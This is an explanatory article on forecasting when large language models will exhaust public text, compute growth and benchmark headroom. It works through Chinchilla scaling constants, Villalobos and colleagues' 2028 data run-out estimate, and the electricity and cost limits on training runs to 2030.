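# Forecasting When AI Will Run Out of Data, Compute and Room to Improve

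## What it means for an AI input to run out

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that people have written, which takes an enormous amount of computing power. Since about 2010, developers have multiplied both the text and the computing power nearly every year, and the models have improved as these inputs grew. Neither can keep growing at that pace forever, because people have written only so much text, and computing power requires chips, electricity and money. The tests researchers use to track progress also have a limit, because no system can score above 100%.

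Forecasters usually express these limits as a run-out date, the date when demand for an input would reach the available supply under stated assumptions. This is a conditional forecast because it depends on those assumptions, most often that current trends continue.

### Why better models needed more text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are mostly words or pieces of words. One token corresponds to about 0.8 of an English word. In pre-training, the first stage of training and usually the one that uses the most text, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. The loss measures the error in these predictions. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, the loss on that token is −ln *p*. Developers average this over many tokens, and a lower average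 means better predictions.

Developers count the arithmetic in FLOP, single operations on a computer. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated that training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. Training compute is then roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

with *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. GPT-3, the model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

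For a fixed compute budget *C*, a developer can train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues recommended the large model, estimating that a tenfold increase in budget called for a model more than five times as large but less than twice the data. Developers broadly followed this advice, and for two years the biggest models grew while their datasets stayed near 300 billion tokens.

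Then Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and came to other advice. They traced part of the disagreement to a technical choice. Kaplan and colleagues had used one learning-rate schedule (the plan by which the adjustments shrink during training) for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their own results in a formula:

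$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*L* is the loss. *E* is the unpredictability of natural text, which even an ideal predictor could not remove, so it limits how far *L* can fall. The second and third terms are the loss added by having too few parameters and by training on too little text. *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants that researchers fit to the results of training runs.

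The published constants were faulty. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data for 240 of the runs from a figure and found that the original fitting routine had stopped too early. Its new fit gives *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, *α* = 0.3478 and *β* = 0.3658.

These constants imply that the large models of the time were trained on too little data for their size. Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, has a size penalty of 0.050 and a data penalty of 0.132, for a loss of about 2.00. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained with a similar amount of compute, has 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Its penalties are 0.081 and 0.075, for a loss of about 1.97. The two losses are close because *E* makes up most of both, but the part above *E* is 14% lower for Chinchilla.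 Chinchilla also scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, more than seven points above Gopher.

The same arithmetic shows why a shortage of text would matter. If a developer has only 300 billion tokens, the data penalty stays at 0.132 no matter how large the model gets.

A compute budget is best split so that one per cent more parameters would lower the loss as much as one per cent more data. Researchers call training with this split compute-optimal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives from this that the best *N* grows as *C* to the power *β*/(*α* + *β*), and the best *D* as *C* to the power *α*/(*α* + *β*). Since *α* and *β* are nearly equal, both exponents are close to one half, and the ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the budget. Besiroglu and colleagues put the ratio at about 20. The faulty constants had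 implied about 70, which did not match the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built. GPT-3 and Google's PaLM were far from this ratio, at about 1.7 and 1.4 tokens per parameter. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that moving to the new split improved performance as much as using 1.75 to 4 times more compute, with larger gains for larger models.

The compute-optimal amount of training text grows with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for about ten times as much text. Many developers overtrain, which means they use more data than is compute-optimal for the size of the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for a fixed training budget. A smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run afterwards, which matters to a company with millions of users. At a given training budget,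 raising the ratio of tokens to parameters fivefold raises the demand for text by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

### Text, compute and test scores run out differently

Training on a text does not use it up, and the same web page can go into this year's training run, next year's, and a competitor's. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024) defines public text as fully used when the dataset of a single training run is as large as the stock, which is the amount of text that exists at a given time. Villalobos and colleagues compare demand with the effective stock, which excludes text whose quality is too low to help and includes an allowance for useful repetition, because a model can gain something from a second or third pass over the same dataset. When demand reaches the effective stock, developers keep all the text they had but lose the option of a larger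 dataset of the same kind the next year.

Computing power is a flow. Using a data centre today doesn't reduce the number of operations it can perform tomorrow, and unused capacity can't be stored. Compute therefore runs out when it can no longer grow on trend. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps records on AI models, found in 2024 that the compute used to train notable models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. It estimated that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly seventy times as much as GPT-3. In a July 2026 summary, Epoch AI put the growth for leading language models since 2020 at about fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of four to six, and named xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest run only doubled each year from now on, the trend would be over, but the largest run in five years would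 still be 32 times larger than today's, compared with about 3,000 times larger on the old trend.

The two inputs also affect each other's run-out dates. When a shortage of chips or electricity slows the growth of compute, developers need less additional text, so text runs out later. Forecasters use the term "binding constraint" for the input whose shortage is currently limiting growth. When they forecast a date for one input, they implicitly assume that no other input will become binding first.

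A test runs out when the best systems all score so close to the maximum that their scores can no longer be used to rank them. Researchers call this saturation, and they call the gap between current performance and the highest possible performance headroom. If a model answers 97% of a test's 500 questions correctly, chance alone moves its score by about 0.8 points either way, so a rival at 98% may just have been lucky. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) distinguishes saturation from two similar situations. In the first, which it defines as stagnation, the leading models are statistically tied well below the maximum score. In the second, they score above humans but remain easy to rank, so the test is still useful. Models may also keep improving after a test is saturated, in ways that the test cannot measure.

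### How to calculate the years left

Let *S* be the stock and *D* the present demand: a year's consumption in the case of a metal, the dataset of the largest training run in the case of text. The simplest estimate is the static life,

$$T = \frac{S}{D}$$

which assumes that demand stays where it is.

Demand for a stock that people consume usually grows. If it grows continuously at rate *g*, total use after *T* years is *D*(e^(*gT*) − 1)/*g*. Setting this equal to *S* gives

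$$T = \frac{\ln(1 + gS/D)}{g}$$

For a reusable stock such as text, past use does not count, and only the size of the next run matters. If demand multiplies by *G* each year, it stands at *DG*^*T* after *T* years, and it reaches the stock when

$$T = \frac{\ln(S/D)}{\ln G}$$

If a stock is 100 times current annual demand and demand doubles every year (*G* = 2 and *g* = ln 2 ≈ 0.693), the static life is 100 years. A consumed stock would last about 6.1 years, and demand would reach a reusable stock after about 6.6 years. The table shows the effect of varying the stock and the growth in turn.

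| Stock (*S*/*D*) | Yearly growth of demand (*G*) | Static life | Consumed stock | Reusable stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 100 years | 6.1 years | 6.6 years |
| 200 | 2 | 200 years | 7.1 years | 7.6 years |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 years | 9.4 years | 10.0 years |
| 100 | 1.5 | 100 years | 9.2 years | 11.4 years |
| 100 | 1.1 | 100 years | 24.7 years | 48.3 years |

When demand doubles every year, doubling the stock delays exhaustion by one year, and a stock ten times larger delays it by a little over three. Slowing growth from 100% a year to 50% adds nearly five years for a reusable stock and about three for a consumed one, without any additional stock. The table also shows that whether use destroys the stock makes little difference when growth is fast, because when demand doubles yearly, the latest year accounts for about half of everything ever used. But at 10% growth, a reusable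 stock lasts about twice as long as a consumed one.

So under fast growth, an error in the growth rate shifts the crossing far more than an error of the same proportion in the stock. Villalobos and colleagues measured the growth of training datasets at 2.4 times a year, with a 95% interval of about 1.9 to 3.0. For a stock of 100*D*, the central figure puts the crossing 5.3 years away, and the interval puts it between 4.2 and 7.4 years away. Epoch AI has also published a growth figure of 3.7 times a year for language datasets, which would shorten the time to 3.5 years. Uncertainty about the stock can matter as much when it is large, as it is for text. Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of the text on the indexed web, before any adjustment for quality, has a 95% interval whose top is sixteen times its bottom. At their central growth rate, that range moves the crossing by about 3.2 years, the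 same as the interval for growth.

Growth in the stock matters less. Dividing *G* by the stock's yearly growth factor accounts for the text people add each year. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year and the stock grows 5%, the crossing in the example comes about four months later. Villalobos and colleagues similarly find that if the web grew by 20% a year instead of 10% for a decade, the additional text would cover about one year's growth in demand.

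The growth rate of datasets also depends on training practice, which can change quickly. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year. If developers still followed Kaplan and colleagues, their datasets would grow about 1.5-fold a year and take 10.6 years to increase a hundredfold. If they follow Hoffmann and colleagues instead, their datasets grow about 2.2-fold a year and take 5.7 years. A better understanding of how to train models thus roughly halved the time left, with no change in the supply of text.

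The formula for a consumed stock comes from an older dispute about limits. In *The Limits to Growth*, a report for the Club of Rome, Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972) used it for metals and fuels. They objected to the static index that was then customary, which assumed constant use. Known reserves of chromium would have lasted 420 years at the rate of use of the time, 95 years if consumption grew by 2.6% a year, and 154 years with that growth and five times the reserves. Petroleum would have lasted 31 years at constant use, 20 with growth, and 50 with growth and five times the reserves.

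Many readers took these figures for predictions. In his commentary on *The limits to growth*, Jean-Marc Jancovici writes that people in France often say the Club of Rome predicted oil would run out in 2000. He replies that the table only recorded the reserves companies knew of in 1970. He is right about the table, but Meadows and colleagues invited the misreading by calling their exponential index the "probable lifetime" of a resource assuming continued growth, an assumption people left out when they repeated the number.

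They thought the index was too simple. In a fuller model, they let the price of chromium rise as the good ore ran out, so miners turned to poorer grades and users used less or switched to other metals. Consumption rose, peaked and then declined, and the reserves lasted 125 years, longer than the exponential index predicted but much shorter than the static one did. Doubling the reserves added 20 years.

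AI inputs allow the same kinds of response. Developers can substitute, for example by training on synthetic data, which is generated by AI models rather than people. They can also become more efficient, reaching the same performance with fewer tokens or FLOP. Suppliers can expand supply after a lead time, the delay between deciding to expand and having the new supply. Rising prices encourage all of these responses, and the forecast itself may too. A published run-out date for text might persuade a laboratory to invest in synthetic data, which would push the date back. It might also persuade publishers that their archives are valuable and should be closed to AI companies, which would bring the date forward. A forecast is performative if publishing it changes the outcome it predicts. It is self-defeating if publication makes it less true and self-fulfilling if publication makes it more true.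 Villalobos and colleagues left synthetic data out of their central projection, but they wrote in the same paper that developers would probably adopt other sources of data before public text ran out.

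## When public human-written text will be fully used

The argument that AI developers will run out of text has four premises: better language models need larger datasets, the supply of usable public text is limited, demand for it keeps growing at its recent rate, and nothing else can replace it. The fourth depends mostly on how well models learn from repeated and synthetic data, which a later section covers. The first three are enough to estimate when the text will be fully used. In the 2024 version of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues estimated 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

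### Whether models can improve without more text

In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, only more text can reduce the data penalty. But a developer whose dataset has stopped growing can still reduce the size penalty by building a larger model. Villalobos and colleagues call this undertraining. They estimate that, with a dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens, undertraining could improve models as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would if the dataset grew too. After that, the gains level off.

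The constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted give nearly the same answer. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on 300 trillion tokens has 15 trillion parameters. Its size penalty is 0.0126 and its data penalty is 0.0106, so its loss is about 0.023 above *E*, the part that no model can remove. An infinitely large model trained on the same text would have only the data penalty. A developer who enlarged the model and dataset together would need about 80 times as much compute to reach that loss. This figure is rough because researchers fitted the formula to far smaller runs. Huge models are also expensive to run. Still, the estimate suggests that progress would slow after the run-out date rather than stop.

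Choosing better text can also partly make up for having less of it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, cites Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers removed duplicates, chose text for quality, and trained on far fewer tokens than the leading laboratories use. The survey describes one of these models as comparable to xAI's Grok 4 on several tests, which is generous given their scores on the 2025 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. It lists 78.1% for Olmo 3 and 92.7% for Grok 4, which means Olmo 3 got three times as many answers wrong. Good selection helps a developer with less text get closer to the leaders, but the leaders might still have needed their larger datasets to reach their current performance.

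### How much usable text there is

Villalobos and colleagues start from the indexed web, the pages that a search engine can find. They estimate the size of Google's index indirectly, by comparing how often certain words appear in a known collection of pages with the number of results Google reports for those words. This gives about 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

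$$\frac{250 \times 10^{9} \times 7{,}000}{4} \approx 440 \times 10^{12}$$

That is 440 trillion tokens. The published median is 510 trillion because it comes from a simulation that draws each quantity from a range of values. The 95% interval runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, and most of its width comes from uncertainty about the number of pages.

They also estimated the size of a smaller and a larger stock of text. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages from which developers have built most open training datasets, holds about 130 trillion tokens (100 trillion to 260 trillion). This is roughly what a developer can get without running its own crawler. The whole web, including pages that search engines cannot reach, holds about 3,100 trillion tokens (1,900 trillion to 5,200 trillion).

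They estimated the amount of text on the whole web from the number of people writing instead of the number of pages. They used the major platforms' user statistics to estimate that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They then scaled this figure to the number of internet users in other years, assuming that each user writes the same amount every year, and added up the years. The total equals about ten years of writing at the 2024 rate.

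Much of that total is out of reach. Social platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion), but this text is probably low in quality and is divided among competing companies. Training on private messages would also violate their writers' privacy. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that even if one developer could use all this text, the data would run out only about a year and a half later.

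Much of the indexed web is also no use for training. Researchers estimate how much is good enough by discarding part of a web dataset and checking whether models trained on the rest get better or worse. In *When Less Is More*, Marion, Üstün and colleagues (2023) got their best results after keeping only 10% of a Common Crawl sample. Based on this and similar work, Villalobos and colleagues are 95% confident that between 10% and 40% of the web, once duplicates are removed, is usable without much loss of performance.

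The usable share could change as text becomes scarce. Researchers have no agreed measure of quality, so Villalobos and colleagues call one dataset better than another if it produces a better model at a similar size. Whether a mediocre page is worth including then depends on what else the developer has. A developer with plenty of good text will skip the page, but might want it after training on the good text ten times. The evidence so far suggests otherwise, since in the experiment by Marion and colleagues adding the rejected text brought no benefit over repeating the best 10%.

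The other adjustment accounts for training on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) had estimated that repeated passes could make a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its size in new text. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the top of this range to 5, because developers usually make one to four passes and reaching the highest values would waste a lot of compute.

Multiplying 510 trillion tokens by 0.2 for the usable share and by 3 to allow for repetition gives about 300 trillion tokens. This matches the effective stock that Villalobos and colleagues report, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Only about 100 trillion of these tokens are distinct, and the rest are an allowance for training on the same text more than once.

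New writing adds little to the supply. Villalobos and colleagues assume that the indexed web grows by between 0% and 10% a year, but the evidence is contradictory, since by their method Google's index has hardly grown in a decade. AI also writes an increasing share of new text. Stanford HAI cites a count by the company Graphite in which AI had written about 52% of newly published online content at the start of 2025. If the web grew by 5% a year and half of that growth were AI text, the run-out date would come about six weeks earlier, so AI text matters less for the date than for the work of separating human text from the rest.

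Developers could also pay people to write. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, with no days off, would produce 70 trillion words in a year. Their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. This new text, about 88 trillion tokens, would nearly double the distinct usable text on the indexed web but postpone the run-out date by only about nine months. The premise that usable text is limited therefore seems safe, even though the limit is uncertain by a factor of ten.

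### From the stock to a date

Villalobos and colleagues estimated demand by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the dataset sizes of about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, which gave the growth rate of 2.4 times a year. They took 10 trillion tokens as the typical size of the largest datasets in 2024. Mosaic AI's DBRX reportedly used 12 trillion, and Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion.

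Datasets grew partly because compute grew, but also because developers used more training tokens per parameter, a change they may not be able to repeat. The ratio rose from 1.7 in GPT-3 to more than 200 in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, as developers first corrected the advice of Kaplan and colleagues and then began to overtrain. If the ratio now stays constant, compute has to grow 5.8-fold a year (2.4 squared) to sustain the same growth in datasets, but it has been growing four- to fivefold.

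Villalobos and colleagues therefore made another projection from compute alone. They combined *C* = 6*ND* with the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, so that *N* = *D*/20, which gives

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20}{6}\,C}$$

The values for *C* come from a forecast of the largest training run in each future year, given physical and economic limits. The compute-based projection stays close to the historical trend until about 2030. After that it slows down, while the historical trend continues at the same rate.

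The final forecast gives the two projections equal weight by averaging their probabilities. If the historical trend implied a 90% chance that demand would have reached the stock by a certain year, and the compute projection implied 50%, the combined forecast would be 70%. Villalobos and colleagues concede that the historical trend seems to contradict reasonable assumptions about compute, but they include it to represent their uncertainty.

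A reader can check the median by hand. With a stock of 300 trillion tokens, demand of 10 trillion and growth of 2.4 times a year,

$$T = \frac{\ln(300/10)}{\ln 2.4} \approx 3.9 \text{ years}$$

Counting from spring 2024, that puts full use of the stock in spring 2028. Extreme assumptions roughly reproduce the interval. A stock of 100 trillion tokens lasts 2.1 years, until 2026, if training datasets grow by a factor of 3.0 a year. A stock of 1,000 trillion tokens lasts about 7.2 years, until mid-2031, if they grow by a factor of 1.9 a year.

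The compute figure also fits the forecast. Villalobos and colleagues expect training runs to use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP when the text is fully used, which the formula converts to 410 trillion tokens. This is more than 300 trillion partly because the web will have grown by then. At 5% a year, 300 trillion tokens would become about 365 trillion by 2028. A run of this size would need a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and which had the largest known training run. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, runs will reach this size 2.9 years after that release, in the middle of 2028. This check uses data from after the forecast, so the agreement is some evidence for it.

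Overtraining brings the date forward. Training at five times the compute-optimal ratio raises demand for text 2.2-fold, which equals about eleven months of growth at the historical rate. Villalobos and colleagues similarly find that this would use up the text about a year earlier, at 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Using a simple model of revenues and costs, they find that even 100-fold overtraining could be profitable and would use up the text by 2025. They keep compute-optimal training as the main case because developers overtrain their most powerful models less. Meta overtrained the smallest Llama 3 model nearly 100-fold but the 70-billion-parameter version only tenfold.

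### Why the 2022 forecast gave an earlier date

The first version of the paper, from 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out much sooner. People often quote its date as 2026 because the abstract said this text would probably be exhausted before then. Looking back in 2024, Villalobos and colleagues gave the predicted year as 2024. The new median is 2028, four years later.

The 2022 version's forecast of demand was about right. By spring 2024 the largest known datasets had reached 10 to 15 trillion tokens. That version had estimated the entire stock of high-quality text at 10 trillion, but the stock was much larger, so developers passed that amount without any visible crisis.

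The estimate rose because two assumptions changed. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues treated high-quality text as a roughly even mix of scraped web pages and curated collections such as books and scientific papers, so the scarcity of curated text limited the total. Penedo and colleagues (2023) then showed that carefully filtered web text could produce better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate of high-quality text fivefold. The 2022 estimate also didn't account for training on the same text more than once. Including this raised the effective stock by another factor of two to five.

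Together these changes multiply the stock by 10 to 25, which accounts for most of the increase from 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, a stock 30 times larger lasts 3.9 years longer, almost exactly the gap between the two forecasts. The estimate rose because researchers learned more about which text is useful and how many times a model can train on it, not because the web became 30 times larger between 2022 and 2024. They may learn more. The stock could also shrink, for example if website owners block the companies that collect training data (discussed in a later section).

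### Dataset sizes since the forecast

On the historical trend, the largest dataset should have reached about 24 trillion tokens in spring 2025 and 58 trillion in spring 2026. It would then reach 138 trillion in spring 2027 and 332 trillion in spring 2028.

Some dataset sizes disclosed in 2025 were above this line. In April 2025, Meta reported about 40 trillion tokens for Llama 4 Scout, and Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3. Other strong models stayed well below it. DeepSeek-V3 used 14.8 trillion tokens in December 2024, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 used 15.5 trillion in July 2025, about as many as Llama 3 a year earlier.

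The two largest figures also cover more than public human-written text. Meta's includes images and video, along with public posts from Facebook and Instagram, which other developers cannot easily collect. Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to generate trillions of the tokens for Qwen3. The largest disclosed datasets kept up with the trend in total size in 2025, but the amount of public human-written text in them probably grew more slowly. If so, developers began using other sources well before they had fully used that text, as Villalobos and colleagues expected.

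According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing dataset sizes, parameter counts and training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. The survey describes the leading datasets only as "tens of trillions of tokens" and says the recent data are incomplete. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on how much they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with lower scores in areas such as data sources and compute.

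Outsiders can often estimate the compute of a secret training run, but they can't work out from that alone how much text it used. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If xAI had used all of it for compute-optimal pre-training, the dataset would have been 41 trillion tokens. With fivefold overtraining, it would have been 91 trillion. Stanford HAI puts Grok 4 at three trillion parameters, and if every parameter took part in every prediction, *C* = 6*ND* implies only 28 trillion tokens. The trend in dataset size at the time was about 30 trillion, so Grok 4 might have been on the trend or far above it. It might even have been below the trend, because developers now use part of their compute for later training stages, in which a model is trained to solve problems and needs little new text.

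The 2024 scenario with 100-fold overtraining looks wrong, because it implied that the largest dataset would reach about 300 trillion tokens in 2025, more than seven times the largest disclosed figure above. The median forecast could still come true, but only if the largest dataset grows roughly eightfold between spring 2025 and spring 2028 and public human-written text supplies most of that growth.

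### Claims that the text has already run out

Some prominent people in AI think the date has passed. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start Safe Superintelligence, told the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that the field had reached "peak data". In January 2025 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that AI companies had basically exhausted the sum of human knowledge for training in 2024. Stanford HAI writes that leading researchers consider the pool of high-quality text exhausted, but it doesn't name them, and it cites the forecast of 2026 to 2032 in the same passage.

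These statements conflict less than they seem to, because the date depends on which text one counts. The table applies the same calculation (10 trillion tokens in spring 2024, growing by a factor of 2.4 each year) to different definitions of the stock. It assumes that 20% of each stock is usable and ignores growth of the web.

| Text counted | Trillion tokens | Demand reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text, as estimated in 2022 | 10 | Spring 2024 |
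| Common Crawl, filtered, read once | 26 | Mid-2025 |
| Indexed web, filtered, read once | 100 | End of 2026 |
| Indexed web, filtered, with repetition | 300 | Spring 2028 |
| Indexed web, unfiltered, read once | 510 | Autumn 2028 |
| Whole web, unfiltered, read once | 3,100 | End of 2030 |

Musk was probably wrong if he meant that developers had already trained on all usable text. The largest disclosed datasets of 2025 contained at most 40 trillion tokens, while the indexed web has about 100 trillion distinct usable tokens. But the estimate of the effective stock is uncertain enough that he could have been right. At the bottom of its interval, the stock contains only about 33 trillion distinct tokens.

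The claim is more plausible for text that is easy to get. The strictest filter keeps 10% of Common Crawl, which leaves only 13 trillion usable tokens, about as many as the largest known datasets contained in 2024. Researchers at a laboratory that had used all of these could reasonably say that the data had run out, because to get more they would have to crawl more of the web themselves, accept lower-quality text, or pay for it.

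Sutskever seems to have meant something else by "peak data". He compared data to a fossil fuel and said that compute keeps growing while there is only one internet. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web grows by at most 10% a year, which supports his point. Peak oil is the point of highest production, when much of the oil is still in the ground, so peak data in this sense could arrive years before the text is fully used. But if he meant that datasets had already stopped growing in 2024, Qwen3 is a counterexample, unless we exclude tokens written by other models.

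A laboratory might also say text has run out when adding more no longer seems worth the cost. Under the constants estimated by Besiroglu and colleagues, the data penalty falls by 0.057 when training data grows from 300 billion to 1.4 trillion tokens, as it did between DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. The penalty falls by 0.009 when training data grows from 15 trillion to 36 trillion tokens.

Sutskever and Musk had seen datasets that outsiders have not, so their claims deserve some weight. But neither gave figures that would let others check those claims, and not everyone in the industry has been so certain. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would halt the scaling of AI systems, as Villalobos and colleagues note.

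The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years, published a more recent assessment in November 2026. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the twelve main conclusions of this third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*. The first is that scaling, which means building AI with ever more compute and data, is "running into data and compute constraints". *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) describes the data constraint as a shortage of new, high-quality data and the compute constraint as cost.

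This is a weaker claim than Musk's, since a developer can run into a constraint long before the text is gone. The conclusion as Smith lists it also gives no date and does not specify whether data or compute is the binding constraint, which makes a large difference to the run-out date. According to Constantin, the panel expects the next advances to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason. If developers move in that direction because of the cost of compute, their datasets will grow more slowly than they have in the past, and public text will last beyond 2028.

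## When compute can no longer grow on trend

The run-out date for public text depends partly on how fast compute grows. The compute of a training run is the product of four quantities:

$$C = n \times p \times u \times t$$

Here *n* is the number of chips, *p* the peak speed of each chip, *u* the fraction of that speed the developer achieves, and *t* the length of the run. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A hundred thousand of them running at 40% of peak speed for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, somewhat less than xAI used for Grok 4.

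The growth rates of these factors multiply too. Compute has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs contributed a factor of 1.4 to this yearly growth and cheaper computing about 1.35. That leaves a factor of about 2.6 for everything else, mostly larger purchases of chips. If runs stopped getting longer, this remainder would have to grow 3.7-fold a year to keep total compute on trend.

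A developer can use only as many chips as the factories will supply, the electricity grid can power and investors will pay for. The lowest of these limits applies, so more money doesn't help a developer who has no power connection. The trend therefore ends when developers reach the first of these limits.

### Early forecasts based on cost

"AI and Compute", a 2018 analysis by OpenAI researchers, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, growing more than tenfold a year. It increased 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

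In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) estimated how long anyone could afford to keep compute growing on trend. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $10 million. Because chips were getting cheaper, he expected the cost of the largest training run to grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, a little more slowly than its compute. He assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and a government at most $200 billion, or 1% of American GDP, the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. Companies would then reach their limit in 2022 or early 2023, and the American government in 2023 or 2024. If specialised chips made compute a thousand times cheaper, the trend might last until 2028.

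Carey called these dates upper bounds. His formula mistakenly treats 0.97 years per tenfold increase as 0.97 tenfold increases per year, but correcting this makes the company and government dates less than six months earlier. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a US House committee that he expected the trend to continue for five years, which Carey considered bold.

In *AI and Compute*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) extended the same trend further. They calculated that the cost of a leading model would exceed US GDP in June 2026, or in November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubled every two years. Chip supply would become a limit even sooner, because by December 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Ten times as many chips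 would have delayed this by only one year.

The trend had ended well before any of these dates. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* counts about ten doublings in the compute used for the largest training run between 2015 and 2018, and less than one between 2018 and 2021. GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3 may have cost between $5 million and $12 million, so developers were nowhere near the limits Carey had set. Lohn and Musser also noticed this and suggested that the trend might already have started to slow.

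They were right that the trend couldn't last, but they underestimated the slower growth that followed. They wrote that future progress would depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, and they described a $2 billion training run as very expensive but affordable for a nation-state. A few years later, xAI spent nearly $10 billion on hardware for the second phase of Colossus, one of its data centres. From GPT-3 in 2020 to Grok 4 in 2025, the compute of the largest run increased more than 1,600-fold.

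The growth rate was the main source of Carey's error. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 4.1-fold annual growth in compute for notable models since 2010. If Carey had used that rate and assumed that computing got 1.35 times cheaper each year, his method would have put the $20 billion run in 2025 and the $200 billion run in 2027.

### What a training run in 2030 would need

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) examined whether electricity, chip production, data and communication delays would allow training compute to keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. The largest runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and six more years of that growth would bring them to 2 × 10²⁹, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. The study did not consider whether anyone would pay for a run of that size.

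The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips. One such chip needs about 1,700 watts at peak, once cooling and other equipment are included, so the whole system needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected three developments to reduce the power it needs:

- Chips were performing about 1.28 times more operations per watt each year, which comes to a factor of 4 by 2030.
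- Developers would switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which roughly halves the energy per operation.
- Runs would last three times as long, so that fewer chips could do the same work.

Together these reduce the power by a factor of 24:

$$27\ \text{MW} \times \frac{5{,}000}{4 \times 2 \times 3} \approx 27\ \text{MW} \times 200 \approx 6\ \text{GW}$$

Without the switch to 8-bit numbers, the same run would need about 11 gigawatts. Even 6 gigawatts is a lot for one customer. A large aluminium smelter draws about 1 gigawatt, and all the data centres in the United States together drew about 20 on average in 2024.

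To see whether a developer could get that much, Epoch AI started with the peak capacity of American data centres, about 40 gigawatts. If that grew 15% a year, it would reach about 90 gigawatts by 2030. Ordinary internet and cloud services would use about 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one run, it could use about 8 gigawatts, spread over several sites. Since AI gets only the capacity that other services don't use, the result depends heavily on the growth rate. With 10% growth the company would have only about 3 gigawatts for the run, and with 20% about 16. Epoch AI's own range is 2 to 45 gigawatts.

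Delays are a bigger obstacle than cost to getting more power. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 the electricity supply for a training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips. Developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but connecting a new plant to the grid takes about five years, and completing a transmission line takes about ten.

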